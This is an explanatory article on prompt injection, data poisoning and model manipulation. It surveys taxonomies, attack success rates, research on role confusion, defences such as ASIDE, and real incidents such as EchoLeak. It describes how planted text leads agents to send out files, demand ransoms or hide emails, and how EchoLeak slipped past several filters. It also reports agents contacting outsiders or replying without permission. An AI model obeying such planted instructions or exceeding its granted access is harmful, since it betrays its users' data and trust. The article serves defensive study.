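# Prompt injection, data poisoning and model manipulation: attacks on machine-learning systems and their automation

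## Machine-learning systems and the ways they are attacked

Machine learning is a way of building software whose behaviour comes from examples. To make a spam filter, a developer gathers many thousands of labelled messages, and a training procedure adjusts the program until its answers match the labels, without anyone writing the rule it ends up with. Face recognition, fraud detection and chatbots are built in broadly the same way, so anyone who can influence the examples, or the inputs that the finished program receives, has some influence over what it does. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit this weakness and of defences against them.

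Prompt injection is text that a language model follows as an instruction when it should treat it as data or as lower in authority. Data poisoning means adding or changing training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Model manipulation means either misleading a trained model with crafted inputs or altering its weights or files. A person can carry out any of these attacks by hand, but software can also write, test and launch them without anyone acting on each one, which changes how much a given weakness matters.

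### How a language model is made and used

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with its own number. The model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with the incoming tokens. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. To produce text, the software picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the calculation again. The choice is usually partly random, so the same request can produce different answers, and an attack that fails once may work on the next try.

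The weights get their values in stages. In the first, pretraining, the training procedure takes a passage of text, compares the model's probabilities with the token that follows, and adjusts every weight slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this an enormous number of times. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference work from the US standards institute NIST, cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens of training text. No team of people could read that much, and developers collect a good part of it from the open web, where anyone can publish.

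A pretrained model continues text, so developers train it further to answer questions helpfully. Fine-tuning trains it on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, such as good answers to typical requests. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In the version that made chatbots practical, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and its predictions supply the score. Developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks with a checkable result, such as writing code that must pass tests. A model learns to refuse harmful requests mostly during these later stages, but much of its ability to fulfil them stays in the weights, which is why attackers try to elicit it.

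Once training ends, a model's weights normally stay fixed, but the contents of its context window change from one use to the next. The context window is the stretch of tokens that the model takes into account when it computes the next one. It typically holds a system prompt (the application developer's standing instructions), the user's messages, the model's earlier replies, and any documents the application has fetched to help with the request. The model receives all of this as one sequence.

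An agent is a language model that uses tools and takes actions over several steps. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), joint guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, describes a typical agent as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding" software that gives it tools. The model's output names an action, such as opening a web page or running a command. The scaffolding carries out the action and adds the result to the context window, which the model uses to produce the next action. This loop makes agents useful, but it can also put text from a stranger's web page in the same sequence of tokens as the owner's instructions.

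### How to describe an attack

NIST has been trying to standardise the terminology for some years. *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019) was a first draft, which a 2023 edition replaced. The latest finished edition is by Vassilev and colleagues (March 2025). NIST (2026) published a draft of its successor on November 9 and is taking comments until December 18. The new draft concentrates on attacks against agents and has a separate index for them. It also uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the older text has "AI". Its stated organising scheme is the familiar one of sorting attacks by stage, goal, capability and knowledge.

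Attacks on machine-learning systems take place during training or use. During training, an attacker might control part of the data, its labels, the weights or the training code. During use, the attacker usually has to work through the model's input. Language models complicate this a little because one company may pretrain a model, another fine-tune it and a third build the product, so damage done early affects people who had no part in it. A backdoor is behaviour built into a model that appears only when a particular trigger is present. It involves both stages, because the attacker plants it in training and activates it in use.

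Vassilev and colleagues base their account of attackers' goals on the classic trio of computer security. An attack on availability stops other people from getting timely service, for example by feeding a model inputs that take unusually long to process. An attack on integrity makes the system produce output that suits the attacker. An attack on privacy obtains restricted information. For generative systems they add misuse, where the attacker gets around restrictions set by the system's owner. Misuse includes jailbreaks, which are inputs that users write to get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak, but is more often the victim in indirect prompt injection, where the hostile text sits in content that the model reads while working.

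An attacker's goal and technique vary independently. The NIST index lists indirect prompt injection under availability, integrity and privacy because the same planted text could stall an agent, corrupt its answer or make it send a file to a stranger. A report that an attack "worked" is therefore incomplete without the attacker's goal.

Attackers can have several kinds of access to a machine-learning system. Query access, the ability to send requests and see the replies, is available to anyone with an account. "Resource control" is NIST's term for the ability to change documents or web pages that the model will take in later, and for many products sending an email is enough. Control over a particular model's training data is harder to get, although scraping the web for data makes it available to more people. Control over the model means being able to change its weights, which anyone can do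 if the weights are free to download, and which is sometimes possible through a fine-tuning service that the developer sells.

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including its architecture and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing beyond the system's responses to queries. Grey-box attacks involve partial knowledge, such as having the weights but not the training data. Few real attackers have full knowledge, and researchers study white-box attacks mainly to test how a system performs in the worst case. Keeping a model's details secret offers limited protection, because attacks developed on a downloadable model sometimes work on a closed one too.

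These dimensions sort the main classes of attack roughly as follows. NIST's own names, where they differ, are in brackets.

| Class | Stage | What the attacker controls | Usual goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafted inputs (evasion) | Use | The input to the model | Integrity |
| Prompt injection | Use | Text that enters the context window | Integrity, privacy, availability, misuse |
| Data poisoning | Training | Some of the training data | Integrity, availability, misuse |
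| Altered models (model poisoning) | Training, or before the model reaches its user | Weights or model files | Integrity, availability, misuse |
| Privacy and extraction attacks | Mostly use | Queries to the model | Privacy |

Privacy and extraction attacks recover information that a system's owner meant to keep secret, such as personal details in the training data, the system prompt, or the model's weights. An attacker who extracts the weights can then mount white-box attacks on the system.

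Other bodies classify attacks differently. OWASP's *Input threats*, from a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, groups evasion, prompt injection, data extraction, model theft and the exhaustion of computing resources together because an attacker can carry out all of them by crafting inputs to a running system. This grouping is useful for someone defending a system's inputs, while NIST's is better for working out what an attacker would need. Under either scheme, the label on an incident is not very informative by itself, and the same event can be called "agent hijacking" in one document and "indirect prompt injection" in another.

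### How to measure an attack

Designers of encryption can often prove that a scheme is secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues point out that no comparable proofs exist for the machine-learning algorithms in common use, and that most defences are "adopted because they appear to work in practice". The evidence comes from trials in which people attack a system and count how often they succeed. These trials are called red-teaming when the system's owner consents, as is usually the case.

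The resulting attack success rate can be calculated per attempt or per scenario. The per-attempt rate is the number of successful attempts divided by the total number of attempts. The per-scenario rate is the share of test scenarios in which the attack reached its goal, and the tester must also report how many attempts each scenario allowed. The two rates are equal if each scenario allows only one attempt, but can differ widely if it allows more.

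A low success rate per attempt can mislead because it can still mean many successful attacks. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a public competition, run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 people launched more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models. Each model's success rate was calculated over all attempts. If the attacks were spread evenly, each model would have faced about 21,000, and a 1% success rate would mean about 200 successful attacks. At least one attack succeeded against every model.

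*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a January 2025 report by CAISI, NIST's centre for AI standards, uses the per-scenario form. CAISI ran its tests in AgentDojo, a framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging program Slack. In each scenario, the agent is doing a legitimate task when it encounters data containing an instruction to do something harmful. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the harmful task. The average success rate across five harmful tasks was 57% when CAISI tried each attack once and 80% when it tried each one 25 times.

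If an attack has probability *p* of working on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* tries works is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If every scenario had the same 57% chance, the probability of all 25 tries failing would be below one in a billion. The measured success rate of 80% implies that the scenarios differed greatly. In some, the attack worked almost immediately, and in others it hardly ever worked. Repetition makes an unreliable attack dependable, but it helps much less in scenarios where the chance per try is close to zero.

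Average success rates also hide differences in harm. CAISI's five tasks ranged from a harmless email sent to an untrusted address to an attack in which the agent emails out a user's largest files, deletes the originals and demands a ransom. Getting the agent to download and run a malicious script had a high success rate and serious consequences. Large-scale data theft succeeded less often, but a company would still be foolish to ignore it.

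Comparing rates across studies is even riskier. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat a measured rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. That probability depends on what counts as success, which goals the attacker pursues and under what conditions, and how the testers combine the results, for instance whether they score one try or the best of several. If two studies differ on any of these, a rate of 65% in one and 40% in the other may not show which attack is better. The paper likens this to a medical trial that invalidly compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another, and it identifies equivalent errors in well-cited work on jailbreaks.

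The success rate also depends on who or what judges whether each response counts as a success. The judge may be a human reviewer, a second language model or a simple search for particular words. Each only approximates the criterion the testers care about, so changing the judge can change the rate even when the system under test stays the same.

The largest gap in success rates tends to be between fixed attacks and adaptive ones, which the attacker changes in response to the defence and to earlier failures. NIST, explaining why it supports red-teaming competitions, notes that real attackers keep looking for new attacks and tailor them to particular targets and defences. In CAISI's tests, the agent ran on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024, then among the best models at resisting this kind of attack. The strongest attack already in the framework succeeded in 11% of cases.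 Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks against that model, using some of the workspace tasks and holding others back for the test. On the held-out tasks, the best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, which they were not designed for.

The model is long out of date, so the 81% figure is no guide to current ones, but the jump from 11% is still informative. Testing a defence only against a fixed list of known attacks is a fairly weak test, and a low attack success rate should carry little weight until someone has tried to beat that defence in particular. Adapting an attack requires feedback, usually from many queries. OWASP therefore recommends limiting how fast any one user can query a model, since slowing the experiments makes the attack harder and leaves more time to notice it.

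### Attacking AI and attacking with AI

"AI attack" can mean an attack on an AI system, such as an injected instruction that makes an email assistant forward private messages, or an attack that somebody carries out with one, such as a criminal using a language model to find a flaw in an ordinary web server. In the second case, the server need not contain any machine learning. The two kinds of attack need different remedies, since patching the server would not protect the email assistant. NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), a preliminary draft, makes a similar distinction for defenders, between managing the security risks of AI systems and using AI to improve security.

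An agent can also cause harm without having been attacked. The October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA uses the term "control incident" only for significant actions that breach the operator's limits and that neither the operator nor any adversary told the agent to take. To the victim, a break-in caused by planted text, which the definition excludes, may look identical to one the agent carried out unprompted, and investigators may need the full contents of the context window to tell them apart.

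A single campaign can use AI to attack AI. Vassilev and colleagues describe how red-teamers already automate such attacks, with one model writing them, a second serving as the target and a third judging the results, so that no person has to refine each attempt. The campaign can then extend to ordinary software. When CAISI gave its test agent a command line on a simulated user's computer, injected text could get the agent to download and run a program from an untrusted address. An attacker who manages that can run any code on the machine and use it to begin a conventional intrusion, with or without a language model.

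## How prompt injection works

An application built on a language model usually combines three kinds of text: a system prompt *s* from the developer, a message *u* from the user, and data *d*, such as web pages, emails, tool results and stored notes. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, write this context as *C* = ⟨*s*, *u*, *d*⟩. The model should follow the instructions in *s* and *u* and use *d* only as information. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker gets text into *d* that the model treats as an instruction, and the model responds in a way that goes against the intent of *s* or *u*.

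In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. The hostile text is in the user message *u* and overrides the system prompt *s*. For example, a customer might type something that makes a shop's assistant ignore the shop's rules. User messages carry some authority, so the model's error is letting a lower-ranking instruction override a higher-ranking one.

Both forms depend on what the developer and the user intended, which can be hard to establish from the text alone. *Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) uses a definition that is easier to score, in which the added text makes the application carry out an injected task instead of its original one. Taken literally, this definition excludes an attack that makes an agent email a file to a stranger if the agent also finishes its original task.

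Suppose a developer builds a news assistant and instructs it, in the system prompt, to write short, accurate summaries. A user asks it to summarise an article about a bridge repair. Near the bottom of the article, somebody has added an instruction for any AI system reading the page to write its summary in rhyme. The injection succeeds if the assistant writes in rhyme, and fails if it writes an ordinary summary or mentions that the article contains an odd request. A rhyming summary does no harm, but an instruction to hand over the user's files would exploit the same weakness.

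### How researchers found it

Jonathan Cefalu of Preamble, an AI security company, reported the weakness to OpenAI under the name "command injection". Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) dates the report to May 3, 2022, and records that OpenAI confirmed receipt the same day. Preamble kept the report private until September 22, when other people had already found the problem and were discussing it in public.

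Riley Goodside had posted examples on Twitter earlier that September. Goodside asked GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, to translate a sentence into French. The sentence was an instruction to ignore the request and output a taunt, and GPT-3 output the taunt. It did so again after Goodside added a long warning to the request that the text might contain directions meant to trick the model.

Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name "prompt injection" for this attack and explained why it was a security problem. A Twitter user had used the phrase in May, but it had not caught on. Developers were building products by joining a fixed instruction to whatever a user typed, so any user could also give the model instructions. Within days a recruitment startup launched a Twitter bot that worked this way, and users got it to reveal its instructions and to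 threaten the president. Willison (2022), in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, contrasted the attack with older web exploits, which competent engineers knew how to defend against.

In all these examples the attacker talked to the model directly. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) pointed out that an attacker can also reach a model indirectly once it can search the web or read email. They introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other systems. When a user opened a page with the Bing Chat sidebar enabled, text on the page that the user couldn't see could still influence the model. An attacker could also send the text by email or place it in code that a programming assistant would later read, and didn't need an account with the service for any of these attacks.

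### One sequence of tokens

The news assistant's software fetches the article and joins it end to end with the instructions, which Zhong, Miao and colleagues call concatenation in *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025). The line about rhyming therefore reaches the model in the same form as the user's request.

Most current systems use special tokens, called role markers, to show where the system prompt, the user's message or a tool result begins and ends. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) traces them to a formatting trick. An early language model given a question might continue with another question, since lists of questions are common in ordinary text. People found that typing labels for the two speakers made an answer the more likely continuation. Developers later replaced these labels with dedicated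 markers that the software inserts and users cannot control, and gradually used them for more purposes, including showing how much authority a passage has.

A role marker is a token that a language model learns to take into account when it processes the text that follows. A processor can block the execution of a region of memory that holds data, whatever the data contains, but a standard language model has no equivalent mechanism. Tokens after a tool marker have to affect the output, because a useful summary depends on the article. The model must therefore learn which kinds of influence are acceptable.

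A conventional language model starts with no separate record of whether each token belongs to an instruction or to data. It first looks up the token's embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) note in *ASIDE* that a given token has the same embedding in either role. The word "write" therefore has the same embedding in the user's request and in an injected instruction, and the later layers have to use context to determine which one to act on.

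Much of a language model's training pushes it towards compliance. In ordinary text, a request is often followed by something that answers it, so pretraining teaches the model to continue that way. Fine-tuning then rewards good responses to requests, and in most of these examples the request is genuine. A model could do well on them by acting on anything phrased as a request, without checking where it came from. Developers do add examples in which the model should ignore an instruction in the data, but the model may not learn the intended lesson. Ye and colleagues cite research in which models fine-tuned to keep roles apart relied on a token's position instead.

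Models sometimes need to follow instructions in data, so developers cannot simply train them to ignore all such instructions. For example, a user may ask a coding agent to install a program by following the steps in the program's manual, which a stranger wrote. The agent should follow those steps because the user asked it to, but it should still ignore an instruction in the manual to provide the user's passwords.

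When the news assistant begins its summary, its context contains both a request for a summary and a planted request for a rhyme. If the planted request has enough influence, the assistant will probably begin in rhyme, and once it has written the first line, it will tend to continue the verse.

### Evidence from inside the model

Earlier experiments had shown that moving an instruction from one role to another often left a model's output unchanged. The model might fail to identify the role, or it might identify the role correctly but give it too little weight. Both failures could produce the same output, so Ye and colleagues looked at the numbers inside the model.

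The researchers used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict some property of a text from a model's internal activity while it processes that text. They took passages of ordinary web text and wrapped each one in five different sets of markers: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. Because the words were identical across the five versions, the probe could learn only the markers' effect on the model's internal activity. In real conversations, text with user markers also sounds like a user, so a probe trained on them could have learned to detect either the markers or the style.

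They then ran the probes on a sample of 200 real conversations with the wrong markers, using four models with downloadable weights. When text written by users carried tool markers, the probes still assigned it a 76% to 88% probability of being user text and at most a 20% probability of being tool output. For one model, changing the marker from user to tool lowered the user probability only from 88.2% to 85.2%. Sounding like a user had much the same internal effect as carrying a user marker, and when style and marker conflicted, style usually had more influence. Ye and colleagues call this role confusion.

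A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use, so the researchers also checked whether role confusion predicted successful attacks. They inserted the same command to send out a secret file into web pages, varied the text around it, and had an agent summarise the pages. Across 1,000 attempts, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe scored the command as least like user text to 70% where it scored it as most like user text. They took the probe's readings before the model generated any tokens. Some wordings might raise both the probe's score and the success rate for an unrelated reason, but the relationship held when the researchers controlled for the role that the surrounding text claimed. In a separate test on jailbreaks, removing the imitated style while keeping the argument cut the success rate from 61% to 10%, which is better evidence that style was a cause.

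The results favour the first explanation, that the four models tested largely did not represent who was speaking. These models had between 20 and 120 billion weights, and larger ones may represent roles more clearly.

Language models contain many attention heads, components that determine how strongly each earlier token influences the processing of the current one. For every head, Hung and colleagues measured the total attention from the last token of the input to the original instruction. This is the sum of α<sub>*i*</sub>, the attention to token *i*, over all the tokens in that instruction. The last token matters because the model computes its first word of output there.

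Certain attention heads attended strongly to the original instruction when the data was ordinary, but shifted their attention to an injected instruction when the data contained one. Hung and colleagues call this the distraction effect, and it was stronger for the more successful kinds of attack. To find these heads, they generated 30 random sentences and added a simple injection to a copy of each. They kept a head only if its average attention to the original instruction on the clean sentences, minus four standard deviations, was higher than its average on the injected sentences plus four standard deviations. Very few heads would pass this test by chance. The same heads could also be used to detect other kinds of injection in other datasets, in five models with 1.5 to 9 billion weights.

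This is weaker evidence about causes than the work on role confusion, because the shift in attention might be a symptom of the model having already begun to treat the injected text as its task. The shift is still a usable warning sign, and Zhong and colleagues used attention patterns to train a detector that tries to locate and remove the injected tokens. The original experiments used single exchanges. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes its evaluation of the method as the first in a realistic agent setting, and replaces the fixed alarm threshold with a trained classifier.

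Damianakis and Psounis treat the two findings as separate decisions by the model, one attributing a passage to a source and the other ranking it as an instruction. They call this a functional abstraction and do not claim that the model's layers work in that order. Text the model represents as the user's would plausibly also draw the attention normally given to the user's instruction, but the two studies used different models and neither tested that link.

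### Hard cases

When a user pastes a web page into a chat and asks for a summary, any instruction on the page formally becomes part of *u*, because the user sent it. Greshake and colleagues still count this as a delivery route for injection, and rightly, because the user meant the pasted text as data. The role marker doesn't help the model here because it labels the whole message as the user's. Defences aimed at tool results can make the problem worse. Damianakis and Psounis cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5.5, which says that early versions of the model became more likely to obey instructions in pasted text after training to recognise injections in tool results. Sometimes the user does want the model to act on pasted instructions, as when they paste a recipe and ask for help following it.

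Suppose a web page asks AI readers to recommend a particular kettle, and a user asks an assistant which kettle to buy. The page's request is an instruction, whereas a statement that the kettle is excellent would only be advertising, which the assistant should weigh like any other claim. If the assistant recommends the kettle because of the request, this is prompt injection, even if the request is in plain view and the kettle is good. If it recommends the kettle because of independent reviews, the attempt has failed, although the answer may look the same. To distinguish the two cases, a tester would have to remove the request and see whether the recommendations changed. Greshake and colleagues warned early on that an injected prompt could produce undisclosed advertising.

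A document can also contain false information without giving any instructions. If a page gives the wrong closing time for a museum and the assistant repeats it, the assistant has treated the page as data, but the data was wrong. This is not prompt injection, but for an agent the consequences can be just as bad. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, use a separate name, agent data injection, for attacks in which an agent acts on attacker-controlled data as though it were trustworthy. They found such vulnerabilities in several widely used web and coding agents. These attacks could succeed even against a model that never mistook data for an instruction.

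Jailbreaking is a different problem from prompt injection, although the literature often mixes the two. A jailbreak needs no planted text and no conflict between *s*, *u* and *d*. A user who disguises a forbidden request as fiction, for example, is still the only person giving instructions. In an indirect injection, the requested action may be acceptable in itself, such as sending an email, but the request comes from a stranger. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests therefore gives little protection against an injection that requests something ordinary.

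Direct prompt injection and jailbreaking overlap. A user might write text that imitates the system prompt to remove a restriction, which is both a direct injection and a jailbreak. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as prompt injection only when it impersonates a more privileged role in this way, while Zhong and colleagues treat jailbreaks in general as the best-known kind of direct injection. A reported success rate for "direct prompt injection" may therefore measure how often a model produced forbidden content, which is weak evidence of whether it would follow instructions in a web page.

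### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison named prompt injection by analogy with SQL injection, a database attack that dates from the 1990s. SQL is a language for giving commands to a database. A badly written website might paste the username a visitor types into an SQL command. If the visitor types a fragment of SQL instead, the database runs it, and the visitor may be able to read or delete everybody's records. In both attacks, a program joins trusted instructions to untrusted text and passes the result on.

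Parameterised queries are a thorough remedy for SQL injection. The programmer writes the command with a placeholder and supplies the username separately, and the database treats whatever fills the placeholder as a value, never as part of the command. Willison hoped that developers could similarly send a model its instructions and data as separate parameters. One OpenAI model already accepted separate "instruction" and "input" fields, but a reader pointed out that injections in the input field still worked. By April 2023 Willison had concluded that the idea was extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to implement on the existing architecture.

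David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in the centre's December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing the two attacks had become dangerous. David C was responding to security professionals who assumed that similar attacks would have similar cures. A database processes commands and values separately, and a parameterised query enforces that separation. A language model has no such separation, because "there is only ever 'next token'", as David C puts it. Delimiters, warnings, detectors and special training are all attempts to add the separation to a system built without it.

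David C prefers to describe the model as a confused deputy, the computer security term for a program with special privileges that somebody with fewer privileges tricks into using them. For example, if a mail assistant can read its owner's whole inbox, anyone who can send the owner a message could trick the assistant into misusing that access. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy by having it check whose authority it is acting on, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". Designers should therefore assume that some injections will succeed and limit what the model can do when one does. David C endorses a rule that Willison arrived at with another developer: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level.

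A second problem with the analogy is that a website never needs to run a username as a command, so blocking this removes no useful function. An assistant, however, often needs to act on what an email says, for instance when a colleague writes that a meeting has moved. Banning all such influence would prevent injection but leave the assistant with little use.

### Contained or eliminated

Damianakis and Psounis describe a growing view that prompt injection can be contained but will probably never be eliminated. David C holds this view because a full cure would need an enforced boundary between instructions and data, which current language models lack. This reasoning applies only to current models, and David C says only that there is a "good chance" the problem will never have a proper fix.

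Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, offer a more general argument. It runs roughly as follows.

1. A useful agent must sometimes act differently because of outside content, such as an email saying that a manager has approved a refund.
2. Whether the action is appropriate depends on facts beyond the email's wording, including who wrote it and whether the approval is real.
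3. The agent can verify some of these facts before acting, but not all of them.
4. An attacker can therefore sometimes write a false message that contradicts nothing the agent has verified and looks just like a genuine one.
5. The agent has the same information in both situations, so any policy it follows must give the same probability of acting in each.

If the agent acts on the message with probability *q*, the attack succeeds with probability *q*, and the agent wrongly refuses the genuine request with probability 1 − *q*. The two error rates add up to 1, so reducing one increases the other by the same amount. A more capable model does no better, because the forged and genuine messages are identical in its input. The best policy depends on how often messages are forged and how much harm each error does. If one in a hundred such messages is forged, the agent should act unless a successful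 forgery does more than 99 times as much harm as a mistaken refusal.

The argument is valid, and its fourth premise is the most open to dispute. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their proof does not show that an indistinguishable forgery will always exist. Whether one does depends on what the agent can check. If refunds require an approval recorded in the company's finance system, the agent can look there and disregard what the email claims. It can also ask its owner. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian reply that each check covers only some claims while attackers can keep inventing others, and that a fully autonomous agent will increasingly have to decide without asking.

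None of the five premises is specific to language models. A human clerk who cannot phone the manager faces the same choice over a forged approval, and companies have long lived with that risk. The argument also covers more than prompt injection as defined here, since a false statement that a manager has approved something need not contain an instruction. It gives a good reason to doubt that any agent can be immune to deception, but does not settle whether models must keep obeying strangers' commands.

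Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also ran experiments to show how much a focus on instructions hidden in data can miss. They wrote 4,200 pairs of work emails that were identical except for one clause, which claimed in one version that the assistant had authority to reply and was neutral in the other. Two of Meta's injection detectors scored between 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These detectors look for the vocabulary of known attacks, which neither version contained.

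When the user had asked only for a summary of the same emails, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B still sent a reply in 54.0% of cases where the email falsely claimed authority and in 49.8% of cases where it did not. The false claim added about four percentage points. Most of the improper replies happened because the model did not keep to the user's request, which better training might well fix. An adaptive attacker, a language model that revised its emails after each failure, got Claude Sonnet 4.6 (since superseded) to send a reply in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails.

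Clear limits from the user can make an agent much less likely to carry out unauthorised requests. In another test, a colleague's message asked the agent to do something it was allowed to do and also to contact somebody outside the organisation, which it was not allowed to do. GPT-5.4 contacted the outsider in 34% of scenarios when the user had not stated this limit, and in none when the user had said that external messages needed approval. For the older GPT-5.2, the rate fell from 65% to 12%.

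Developers could answer David C's architectural argument by building a model that makes the missing distinction. Zverev and colleagues report that, in an earlier study, none of the models they tested reliably separated instructions from data, and that careful prompting and fine-tuning did not solve the problem. Their later method, ASIDE, changes the model itself. The software labels each token as instruction or data according to where it came from. Instruction tokens keep their usual embeddings. For data tokens, the model takes the embedding's numbers in pairs and rotates each pair by 90 degrees. The model therefore starts with different numbers for "write" in an article than for "write" in a request, and nothing an attacker puts in the article can change that.

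They fine-tuned several models with this change on about 52,000 ordinary examples, none containing an attack. To measure separation, they placed an unrelated instruction either among the instructions or in the data. A model scores well if it follows the instruction in the first position but not in the second. ASIDE raised the score by 12 to 44 percentage points, depending on the model, with little loss of usefulness. On four sets of indirect injections, the average attack success rate across models fell as follows.

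| Test set | Standard model | With ASIDE |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text tasks | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, coding tasks | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, in-distribution | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, out-of-distribution | 45% | 36% |

The rotation itself seems to be responsible. The model followed the injected text almost twice as often when that text was given the embeddings meant for instructions and nothing else was changed. So the lack of a built-in distinction between instructions and data comes from how developers currently make language models, and they could change it.

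A probe could tell instruction tokens from data tokens with 100% accuracy in the early layers of an ASIDE model, yet such models still followed many of the injected instructions. Evidently, a model can represent text as data and still follow instructions in it. Better separation removes the confusion that Ye and colleagues measured, but the model must also learn to use the information about where text came from. Results got slightly worse for a few combinations of model and test set. All the models were small by current standards, the attacks came from fixed benchmarks, and each test was a single exchange.

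ASIDE also requires knowing in advance which text is data. This is easy in a program that only sorts or summarises email, because the program should never follow instructions in a message. A better architecture could in principle come close to eliminating injection there. It is much harder for an agent whose owner has told it to deal with whatever the accountant asks for, because the accountant's emails are then both data and instructions. A forged email will carry whatever label the software gives to the real ones.

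## What injected instructions can do to an AI agent

An injected instruction makes an agent use access that its owner has already granted, so the possible harm depends on what the agent can read, change and send. The news assistant that summarised an article in rhyme could only write text, so an injected instruction could do little harm. If the same model could also read and send email, an attacker could use the same weakness to make it send its owner's messages to a stranger.

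*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) reviews 36 published cases, in which the outcomes varied with the agents' permissions. Chatbots produced misleading answers, and office assistants leaked documents. In a 2025 demonstration on Google Assistant, which can control household devices and open other apps, a calendar invitation was enough to operate the devices and start covert surveillance over Zoom. The worst outcomes came from agents that can run commands, because an attacker who gets a program onto the machine no longer needs the language model.

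Giving an agent only the tools it needs for its current task reduces the harm, but those tools are sometimes enough for an attack. An agent that pays its owner's bills must be able to transfer money, so it can also send money to the wrong person. In *AgentDojo*, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that the tools needed for the task were also enough for the attack in 17% of their test cases.

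### Three conditions for data theft

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three conditions that together let an attacker steal a user's data: the agent has access to private data, is exposed to content an attacker could have written, and can send data out. Removing any one condition prevents the theft, but which other attacks this prevents depends on the condition removed.

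An assistant that reads only public web pages has no private data to steal, but injected instructions can still make it give its user a corrupted answer or, if it can send messages, send spam.

If an agent never reads untrusted content, an outsider has nowhere to put an instruction. This prevents every kind of indirect prompt injection, including attacks that destroy data. Exposure to untrusted content is also the hardest condition to remove, because people mostly want agents to handle email, web pages and other people's documents.

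If an agent has no way to send data out, it may still obey the attacker and collect the private files, but the attacker never receives them. Willison notes that vendors usually fix their products by closing the particular route that a researcher has reported. There are many other routes. Loading an image sends a request to the website that hosts it, and the image's address can contain stolen text. A link does the same when the user clicks it. Companies often respond with a list of approved destinations, which someone has to maintain. In a 2025 attack on Salesforce's Agentforce, one of the cases Brodt and colleagues include, researchers showed that an approved domain had expired and that anyone could buy it for $5.

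A single product may be safe until its user connects it to another. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way of plugging tools from different suppliers into an agent, so one tool might supply private data, a second untrusted content, and a third a way to send the data out. GitHub's official MCP server supplied all three. It could read private code and public bug reports, which anyone can file, and it could publish proposed changes where an outsider would see them. Willison advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid having all three conditions at once, because no vendor can check the combination.

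The three conditions apply only to data theft. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test scenario in which a marketing email instructs an assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. No data leaves the inbox, but the user misses the deadline. An attack like this needs only an agent that reads untrusted content and has permission to change something.

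### Cases in real products

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's internal emails and documents. An outsider could add to that material by sending an email. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, reported that researchers at the security firm Aim Labs had found a way to extract data from Copilot's context with a single email, without the employee clicking on anything.

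In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain how the attack got past several safeguards. The email evaded Microsoft's classifier for detecting injections. A filter that should have removed outside links from Copilot's answer missed one. The user's software then automatically fetched an image, which sent the data out. The rules on where images could come from allowed the request because it went through a trusted Microsoft service. Any one of these safeguards would have stopped the theft if it had worked as intended.

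Aim Labs reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished its patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Customers did not have to do anything. According to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction*, the flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and there was no evidence of malicious use. EchoLeak was therefore a demonstration, but on a product companies were using with real data.

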